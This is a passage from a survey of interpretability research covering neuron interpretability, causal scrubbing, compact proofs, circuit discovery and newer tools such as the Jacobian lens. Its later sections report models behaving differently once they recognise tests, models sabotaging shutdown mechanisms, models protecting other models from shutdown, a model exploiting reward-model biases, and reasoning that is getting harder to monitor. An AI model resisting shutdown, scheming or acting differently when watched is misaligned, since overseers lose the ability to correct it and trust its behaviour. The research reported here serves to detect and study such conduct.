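Transcoder errors and feature splitting would matter much less if researchers could interpret a model's own neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they mostly can. Cammarata had earlier helped find some of the best-known evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts.

In the essay, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". By a rough estimate for Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles do one main job, sometimes with minor extensions, and another 7% do two related jobs. Researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Results were similar in models with up to trillions of parameters. By contrast, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023, even by its most generous measure.

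Whether a neuron seems to have one job or several depends partly on how one defines a job. During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and finally also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who looks only at the finished neuron might see two unrelated jobs, but its training history shows how they are connected. Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and thinks it explains most neurons that still seem to mix concepts.

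Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an image network in which researchers had found many neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. The new version had an improved architecture but the same size and training data, and 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of combining unrelated things. This is evidence against the idea that a lack of neurons forces networks to mix concepts, at least in this kind of image model. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that combinations of neurons explained AlexNet better than individual neurons did. But AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

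Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a second model used these to distinguish, with 95% accuracy, passages that activate a neuron from random text. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons mix concepts.

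Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* had already reported in January 2026 that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. However, Ameisen and colleagues found in 2025 that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons on every measure they used when they kept only strongly activated neurons.

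### How many neurons a token needs

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) examines how sparsity changes with size across 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it reports how many neurons had to be kept on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
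|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell with size in all four families, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number to interpret per token still rose about twentyfold. At 286,000 neurons per token, a 100-token prompt involves 28.6 million neuron activations, compared with 23,500 transcoder features for Haiku. This comparison overstates the transcoder's advantage, because the transcoder leaves part of Haiku's computation to error terms, and a graph for a single answer would need only the neurons that affect that answer.

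inneratom-ai found that Goodfire's 7.8% figure excluded the "shared expert", an MLP that processes every token and that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. When the shared expert was included, their model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowered this to 12%, which is still fairly sparse. inneratom-ai hasn't yet tested Cammarata's claim that 90% of poles have one main job, and it has asked Goodfire's researchers to point out any mistakes.

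Other researchers questioned what the essay implies. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings, and Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata replied that the findings aren't a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' unpublished architectures, though some of the techniques probably do.

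Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be correct, just as someone can know what every word in a dictionary means and still have read almost none of the books in a library.

### From readable parts to a checked explanation

A neuron's description can be accurate in a test and still be unreliable across a whole corpus. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and a judge using its description is right 95% of the time, both for passages that activate the neuron and for those that don't. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick 95 of the 100 that activate it but would also wrongly pick about 5,000 others, so fewer than 2% of the judge's picks would be right.

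The small rise in loss after removing weak activations is also an average. Suppose those activations control a fault that affects one token in 10,000, and removing them raises the loss on that token by 5. The average loss rises by only 0.0005. A model with a normal loss of 2 would seem unchanged, even though the investigator had removed the behaviour that needed explaining.

Even perfect labels for a model's parts don't show how the parts combine. In the toy wolf classifier, the labels "snow on the left", "snow on the right" and "muzzle" don't show that either patch of snow is enough for the model to answer "wolf". Testing every combination of parts would show this, but the number of combinations doubles with each added part, from eight for three parts to more than a billion for 30.

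## Can an internal explanation be proved correct?

An experiment tests an explanation only on the inputs tried. Proving the explanation correct would require stating which inputs it covers and showing that its predictions hold for all of them. A computer can try every input to some toy networks. If the input is four whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possibilities. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, which is far too many to try. Even correctly predicting the output for every input wouldn't prove an internal explanation correct, because it also makes claims about how the network produces those outputs.

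### Causal scrubbing

An explanation implies that some activations can be swapped without changing the model's behaviour. *Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) describes a way to test this by making all the permitted swaps at once and checking whether the model still works.

Suppose someone explains a wolf classifier as follows. Neuron A detects snow on the left, neuron B detects snow on the right, neuron D combines them into "snow on either side", and nothing else matters. For each photograph, the program then does this:

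1. It picks a random second photograph that agrees with the first on whether there is snow on either side.
2. It takes A's activation from a third photograph that agrees with the second about the left side, and B's from a fourth that agrees with it about the right.
3. It takes all the other activations from random photographs.
4. It computes D and the output from these borrowed activations.

If the explanation is right, the classifier should do about as well as before. If A really responds to bright pixels, a photograph of snow at dusk will give it the wrong activation, and the classifier will do worse. Redwood Research uses activations from real inputs because zeros and averages can put a network into a state it never normally reaches.

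The team tested a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. In their explanation, two attention heads check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checks the nesting. The scrubbed model kept 88% of its performance with a detailed account of the first two heads, 84% with a detailed account of the third, and 72% with both. More specific claims permit more swaps, which makes the test harder to pass.

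The test also showed that a popular explanation of induction heads was incomplete. It says that these heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. In a two-layer model, this explanation preserved only 35% of the performance. The figure rose to 86% after the team expanded the explanation to let the heads compare three consecutive tokens and added some other routes.

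A wrong explanation can still pass the test. If all the snow in the data is bright, the swaps can't distinguish a snow detector from a brightness detector. An explanation can also score too well by leaving out parts of the network that work against the right answer, as in the circuit benchmarks.

Breaking up correlations can also make a bad explanation look better. If two activations always rise and fall together and each has a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 4. Taking the activations from different inputs reduces the variance of the sum to 2, which improves the model's performance if the variation was harmful noise. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add details to an explanation to expose what it left out.

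Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later said its main contribution was negative results, which helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. Shlegeris thinks nobody has ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. A commenter replied that explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

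Causal scrubbing gives an average over a dataset. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an explanation to prove that a model's accuracy is at least a certain value.

In one study, 151 tiny transformers learned to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one layer with one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so 40 gets about 12 times as much as 38.

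The simplest proof is to run the model on every sequence. Shorter proofs use facts about the model to skip cases. For example, attention produces a weighted mixture, so the researchers could prove that the model handles 10, 25, 40, 7 correctly if it handles simpler sequences such as 10, 10, 40, 7 and 25, 25, 40, 7. This meant they only needed to check sequences with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs also use the way attention grows with the size of the number.

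| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention grows with size | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee weakens because the researchers have to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose it leaves out 100 small contributions, each of which raises or lowers the answer's logit by 0.1. If they are independent, their total is typically about 1, so an answer that leads by 3 almost always stays ahead. But the proof also has to cover the case where they all lower the logit, by a total of 10, so it can't guarantee the answer.

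This happened even in these tiny models. One pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, accounts for nearly all of the head's attention scores, so approximating the scores by this pattern alone causes little error. But the scores come from multiplying several matrices. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too high, which made the guarantee worthless. Multiplying the matrices exactly avoids the problem but makes the proof longer.

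Gross and colleagues suspect that why such errors don't build up across layers often has no short explanation. This would be a serious obstacle in a large model, where a proof would have to assume the worst about everything that a transcoder fails to reproduce. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with arguments about what typically happens, which would give less certainty.

These proofs show that the model is accurate, not that the explanation is correct. Trying every sequence would also prove accuracy, without explaining anything. The evidence for the explanation is that it makes a short proof possible. For proofs of similar length, the guarantees also tended to be stronger for models that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade mechanistic explanations for accuracy and simplicity. But Gross and colleagues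 have so far applied their proofs to one simple task, and they say the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights.

### The search for the smallest circuit

Someone may instead want to prove that a circuit is the smallest that reproduces a behaviour. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads have 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, subsets. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 7 × 10²⁶ years.

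Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether an algorithm could avoid this search in multi-layer perceptrons. They showed that finding a small enough circuit with the same output as the full network on a single input is NP-complete. A program can quickly check a proposed circuit by running it, but no algorithm can always find one quickly unless P = NP.

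Finding a circuit that works for all inputs is even harder (Σ₂-complete), because just checking a proposed circuit requires showing that it works on every input. Many of these problems remain hard even if an approximate answer is enough.

Assuming P ≠ NP, these results rule out a fast method that finds the smallest circuit in every network. Transformers contain multi-layer perceptrons, so there is little reason to expect their worst cases to be easier. But because the proofs concern worst cases, they don't show that the search is hard in any particular trained network, and they don't rule out fast methods that usually find good circuits. For example, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method called CircuitLasso. Doubling the number of places in the model that it examines roughly quadruples its computation, whereas adding just one head doubles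 the number of subsets of heads.

Investigators can also look for a circuit that meets a weaker standard. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit quasi-minimal if it has at least one part it can't do without, though it may still contain many unnecessary parts. To find such a circuit in GPT-2, investigators can put the heads in a fixed order and use a binary search to find a point where removing one more head breaks the behaviour. This takes about eight tests and identifies a head that the remaining circuit needs.

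### Circuits with formal guarantees

A circuit can match the model on every tested input and still fail on a nearby one. Suppose a model computes x + 5 · ReLU(x − 1) and the proposed circuit keeps only the x term. Both give 1 at x = 1, but at x = 1.1 the model gives 1.6 and the circuit gives 1.1.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, rule out such failures with a verifier, a program that computes bounds on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. They join the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input, then use the verifier to prove that the two sets of logits don't differ by more than a chosen tolerance anywhere in that region. Starting with the full model, they remove one part at a time and keep each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

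They compared this with a version that tests only sampled inputs. All the verified circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout a small region around the images, and the table shows how many of the circuits from the sampling version did.

| Images | Sampled circuits that held throughout | Time with sampling | Time with verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes |
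| Digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

The verified circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 7 to 30 neurons or image filters. But the networks were small image classifiers of the kind researchers use to test verifiers, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification can't yet handle leading models. The guarantees also cover only slight changes to particular images, so they may not hold for a new photograph of the same traffic sign.

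A second experiment shows how much a circuit's score depends on the values that replace the parts left out of it. The researchers found circuits by replacing those parts with zeros or averages, then let the parts take any values they could have on a range of inputs. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits stayed within the tolerance.

Published circuits for language models may also be larger than necessary. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested six circuits from earlier research. In two of them, removing 20% of the edges had little effect on how well the circuit matched the model.

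### More than one correct explanation

Even if an explanation matches a network's output on every input, it may not be the only one that does. For example, exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ.

Looking inside the network doesn't always settle which one is right. Suppose a network has four neurons:

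p = ReLU(A − B), q = ReLU(B − A), r = ReLU(A + B), s = ReLU(A + B − 1)

It answers "yes" if p + q + r − 2s is more than ½.

| A | B | p + q | r − 2s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |

An investigator can remove either r and s or p and q without changing the answers. Neurons p and q compute "A without B" and "B without A", while r and s compute "A or B" and "both A and B". Each pair is a perfectly faithful circuit that needs both of its neurons. Someone who finds only one pair could easily report it as the way the network computes exclusive-or.

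Statisticians call a question non-identifiable if the evidence fits several answers equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that non-identifiability is the underlying reason so many findings about neural networks are fragile. It cites a 2025 study in which Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched toy networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour. This happened whether they found a circuit first and then interpreted it, or started with an algorithm and looked for a matching part of the network.

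Even a tiny network can have many valid circuits. Hadad and colleagues describe a network with six parts that outputs its second input. Of its 64 possible subsets of parts, 16 give the right output on every input. Five of these are minimal, meaning that removing any one or more of their parts breaks them. One of the five has a single part, and the other four have two each.

In larger models, the choice of method can determine which of several circuits an investigator finds. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls this perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery.

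More experiments can rule out some explanations. If both inputs to the exclusive-or network are set to 0 and p is forced to 1, the network outputs "yes", but someone who thinks only r and s matter would predict "no". Forcing r to 1 refutes the other explanation in the same way, which leaves the one that includes all four neurons. *The Dead Salmons* proves a similar result for a network with two redundant copies of its input. It also points out that in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations.

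### Explanations of random networks

The dead salmon in that paper's title comes from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned the brain of a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for chance. If someone tests 100 unrelated places and accepts results that chance would produce 5% of the time, about five will look significant.

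According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches can all produce plausible findings in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The tests that scrambled weights to check saliency maps were looking for the same problem. Correcting for the number of tests removes only some of these findings, because a finding can be far better than chance and still no better than what the same method finds in a random network.

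The proposed remedy is to state an alternative explanation for the finding and test against it. For example, an investigator can run the same analysis on B randomised copies of the network and compute

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies that all score lower, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 0.048.

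The paper applies this to BERT, using probes that predict whether a film review is positive. The probes beat random guessing at every layer, but they weren't significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. A random network still passes on information about which words a review contains, and words like "awful" are enough for a probe to do fairly well. The probes can therefore read sentiment from BERT's activations, but their success isn't evidence that BERT computes it.

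Other findings survived comparison with randomised models. Probes identified parts of speech better from BERT's middle layers than from randomised copies. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, probes predicted the locations of places from their names. These probes already did fairly well on the input word vectors, but by the last layers they did clearly better than in copies with randomised layers.

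The paper also recommends reporting how much a finding varies with the data, the random seed and the choice of method. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them. Many of these checks take little compute even for large models, because they reuse saved activations or need only one extra run. But comparison with a random network is a weak test. Both explanations of the exclusive-or network would pass it, since a random network rarely computes exclusive-or.

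### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be the only correct one, as long as it helps people predict or control the model. Shlegeris similarly recommends judging methods that use a model's internals by how well they perform on practical tasks. *The Dead Salmons* largely shares this view, but warns that a test of usefulness can also produce false positives if it has no random network for comparison and no measure of uncertainty.

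Uniqueness matters more for some tasks than for others. Either explanation of the exclusive-or network predicts all four answers, so someone who only wants predictions can use the simpler one. An engineer who wants to stop the network from computing exclusive-or needs to know about both, because removing only one pair of neurons leaves every answer unchanged.

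## What are the alternatives to tracing a finished model in full?

An engineer who can't trace every step of a large model can settle for a partial explanation that answers one specific question, or train a different kind of model whose structure makes certain explanations correct from the start.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that progress had been disappointing. Sparse autoencoders still had large errors, models compensated for ablated parts, and most existing methods struggled with long chains of reasoning and tool calls. Meanwhile, models had begun to show behaviour worth investigating, such as acting differently when they recognise a test. The team still regards full reverse-engineering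 as one bet among several.

The team now starts from a "proxy task", a measurable problem in a current model that stands in for a problem the team expects in future models. It tries the simplest methods first, such as editing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and turns to more complicated methods only if those fail.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic. In tests before its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour 0% of the time, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers recorded its activations on two contrasting prompts, roughly "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". They then subtracted the difference while the model worked:

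v = h(test) − h(real user), h′ = h − α · v

Here α sets the strength of the change. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than this simple vector.

The rise doesn't by itself prove that recognising tests had suppressed the behaviour, because steering might have impaired the model in some other way. Google DeepMind's team calls this a core difficulty. Checking that the model stops mentioning tests isn't enough either, because in one test scenario several other vectors achieved that without making Sonnet 4.5 attempt blackmail.

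In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting causes nobody had thought of. When investigators already know which concept they want to detect or change, simple classifiers and steering vectors do better. Nanda's team had expected classifiers built on a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

### A model that resisted shutdown

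The team's own example began when Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. This could be a sign of self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how the team investigated the behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro without looking inside the model.

Gemini had to solve a series of maths problems, requesting each one with a command. On its third request, a message warned that the next would shut down its machine. Complying meant it couldn't submit its answers. The team ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times.

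| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No instructions about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing a shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but told that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown request comes only after the maths is finished | 100% |

The 7% makes Gemini look more resistant than it was, because the team counted any other action as non-compliance, even an attempt to save its work.

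In the second version, whenever Gemini failed to comply, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to finish the main task or at least keep its progress. This led the researchers to suspect that two instructions conflicted, so they told it which one took priority. The edit is stronger evidence than the written reasoning, which can be misleading, as it was when Haiku worked backwards from a user's answer. The same instructions also stopped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini from resisting in 500 runs each.

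Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence). Palisade's own attempts to clarify the instructions reduced the resistance but didn't eliminate it. Gemini's output also often questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, so the model may not have treated the threat as real.

One reader objected that unclear instructions don't make the behaviour harmless. A model that resists shutdown because it has a task to finish is reasoning in the way that worries safety researchers, and a clear instruction may only outweigh that reasoning in this situation. A reply defending the study distinguished protecting a particular task from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and argued that the experiment gives little evidence of such a tendency. Both readings fit the data. The edits show what the behaviour depends on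 in this setting, but not how Gemini would behave in another.

Later studies are also mixed. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Several models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, and the clarity of the instructions again made a difference. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments in which models protected other models from shutdown. One of the researchers told Fortune that their prompts didn't stress the importance of finishing a task, so Google DeepMind's explanation may not apply there.

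### Objections to the pragmatic approach

Some researchers think the pragmatic approach gives up too much. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from gradual improvements.

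*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers judge internal methods, which take extra work, against simple methods that don't. It says they then keep the methods that score well, whether or not those methods help anyone understand the model.

As a partial answer, Google DeepMind's team suggests that a proxy task can test understanding. For example, researchers can predict the smallest edit to a prompt that will stop a behaviour, then try it. But the team warns that a method can do well on a proxy task and fail at the real one. A lie detector that responds only to statements like "I should lie now" might get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives people without writing such statements.

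### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team previously aimed mainly to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. As of 3 December 2026, it gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It concentrates on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

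One reason is that Claude and other models have caused real incidents, including the break-ins during cybersecurity exercises, and explaining them often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time. Anthropic also wants to catch misaligned behaviour during training and predict how training will affect later models.

Another reason is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

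This is a problem for Google DeepMind's approach of starting with the simplest methods. If Gemini had written nothing about its unfinished maths task, the researchers could still have edited the prompt, but they would have had less idea what to change. Tools that read activations could help researchers work that out without a full trace.

### The Jacobian lens

One such tool is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026. For any activation in the residual stream, it lists the words the activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents the method and tests it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

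An older tool, the logit lens, takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the model's final multiplication to it, as if the layers in between did nothing. This works fairly well near the end of the model but poorly in earlier layers, because the same concept can have a different direction there. The Jacobian lens replaces the skipped layers with their average effect. For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute

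J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

The average covers 1,000 prompts, every position t, and every position t′ from t onwards. J is a matrix of slopes that shows how a small change at layer ℓ typically affects the final layer. The word scores are then

softmax(W · norm(J · h))

where h is the activation, norm is the usual rescaling and W is the final multiplication.

Suppose "spider" has the direction (1, 0) in a middle layer, and the later layers usually turn this into (0, 1), which W maps to "spider". The logit lens applies W directly to (1, 0) and gets some other word. The Jacobian lens first converts (1, 0) to (0, 1), so applying W gives "spider".

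Averaging over many prompts separates the model's general output tendencies from effects specific to one text. It also keeps the compute needed to use the lens low, because J is computed once per layer and each reading then takes a single matrix multiplication. Attribution graphs are meant to show how a concept arose and which later parts of the model used it, but the lens doesn't.

The researchers tested the lens on prompts like "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". It shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To check whether the model uses this concept, they swapped it for "ant". If the activation contains 4 units of the "spider" direction and 1 unit of "ant", the swap changes these to 1 and 4 and leaves the rest unchanged. The model's answer then changed from 8 to 6.

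Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "spider" direction might have contained some of the answer "8", so the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model used that concept before working out the answer.

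In a harder test, the same swap had to work for several questions. For example, replacing "France" with "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly visible in the lens, so a word's absence from the list is poor evidence that the model isn't using the concept.

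Another experiment shows that the lens can display a concept the model isn't using for the task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the concept "Spanish" for "French" in the model. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was visible in the lens during both tasks. The researchers conclude that the concepts in the lens matter for reporting and flexible reasoning but much less for routine processing.

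In the model that had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" even on prompts that the model answered normally. But faulty behavior that has become routine might not appear in the lens at all. The standard version also covers only concepts with single-token names, and its readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. The paper therefore recommends the lens as one monitoring tool among several.

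Nanda independently repeated some of the experiments on an openly available model, in one of the commentaries Anthropic invited from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues.

Newer versions try to reduce the noise. The R-lens uses layer-wise relevance propagation in the backward passes. In October 2026, Anthropic described the J++ lens, which adds two changes. It groups similar activations, computes a separate J for each group and combines them with learned weights. These weights mostly discard groups that give poor readings. It also filters out meaningless words. In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens, though Anthropic describes the work as preliminary.

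### Asking a model about activations

A list of words can be hard to interpret. If the lens shows "user", "age" and "doubt", the model may represent the user's stated age as doubtful, or it may represent a user who has doubts about getting older. In December 2025, Anthropic published work on activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary language. An investigator could ask such a model directly whether it represents the user's stated age as true.

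An oracle's answers can be fluent and wrong. It might also guess from the topic of the conversation, which can be read from the activations, without detecting the belief in question. Investigators can test for this using models with a planted secret, where they know the right answer and it can't be inferred from the conversation. In a more practical test, Karvonen and colleagues found that such a tool didn't help to predict the effect of editing a prompt.

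Natural language autoencoders, which helped diagnose Opus 4.6, describe activations without being asked questions about them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that training them to reconstruct activations doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being understandable or faithful. In principle, the two halves of the tool could develop a private code in which false details help with reconstruction.

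The group therefore tested whether the descriptions contain correct information, such as a user's occupation when the context implies it. The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models the group examined. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that users still can't tell which part of an activation led to a statement, so each important statement needs its own check.

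### AI agents as investigators

People don't have time to read thousands of descriptions and test every hypothesis, so AI agents now do much of this work. Agents wrote the neuron descriptions for Tigges and colleagues, and the investigator that renamed a function's inputs to expose Gemma's mistake was also an agent. An agent typically reads a transcript, suggests a cause, edits the prompt or steers the model, and compares many answers with and without the change.

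Agents can produce false findings as quickly as true ones, because an agent that tries many edits will find some that seem to work by chance, as in the dead salmon experiment. Repeating the successful edits on new samples removes most of these errors and doesn't require a person to read anything.

Interpretations are harder to check than measured effects. A second model often does the checking, as it did for the neuron descriptions. In the shutdown study, Google DeepMind used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify its own reasoning, and people checked a sample of the classifications. The human check matters because a model may share the blind spots of the model it judges.

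Planted faults, like those in AuditBench, let investigators check the whole process. But success with planted faults may not carry over to real ones, for which nobody has a list of correct answers.

### Steerling-8B

The tools above all explain models trained only to perform well. Guide Labs, a company that sells interpretable models, instead builds explanations into the training. Its August 2026 paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

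The paper sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The first is agreement, which means that the scores predict what happens when someone changes the model or its input. If Δ is the actual change in a logit and Δ̂ is the change that the scores predict, then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

for some chosen tolerance ξ. The second condition is validity, which means that training has prepared the model for that kind of change. A plain gradient can fail the first condition because it describes only tiny changes. Replacing a word with zeros fails the second if the model has never seen such an input.

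Steerling-8B meets the validity condition for missing words because it was trained to fill in text with a random share of the tokens masked, from almost none to nearly all. To measure a word's effect, an investigator masks it and records how far the logit falls.

This is still leave-one-out attribution, so interactions cause the same problem as in the "not bad" example. Training on masks makes the measurement more trustworthy but doesn't determine how to divide the credit.

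For concepts, Guide Labs inserts an extra layer between the transformer and the final multiplication. The logit for a token y is then an exact sum:

logit(y) = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the residual, the part that no concept accounts for. Suppose the logit for "goal" is 7, with 4 points from "football", 2 from "match reports" and 1 from the residual. Removing "football" at this layer lowers the logit by exactly 4. No slope or imitation network is involved, so there is no approximation error. The sum doesn't explain how the transformer decided that the text was about football, however, and the paper doesn't claim that the whole model is understandable.

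Guide Labs had to name the concepts before training began, so it built a system called Atlas that extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. Guide Labs then trained a program to label over a trillion tokens of text with these concepts.

A concept's name can still omit some of what the concept encodes. The paper gives the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its contribution to the logit would be numerically correct, but someone looking for gender bias would overlook the concept. Preventing this requires separate checks of what each concept encodes, even when the contributions sum exactly to the logit.

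The residual matters for a similar reason. The equation would still hold if the residual supplied the entire logit and the named concepts contributed nothing, just as an attribution graph still matches the model if error terms account for the entire output. The paper therefore requires developers to report the residual and set a minimum share of the prediction that the concepts must explain. In its experiments, this share grew as the models were trained with more compute.

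### What the concept layer costs

Guide Labs compared models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of training computation, using both models that generate one token at a time and diffusion models like Steerling-8B. The layer changed the exponents of the scaling laws by a small, fixed amount, and Guide Labs concluded that the penalty for interpretability doesn't grow with model size. Larger models also identified the concepts more accurately, and their internal representations matched the concept labels more closely.

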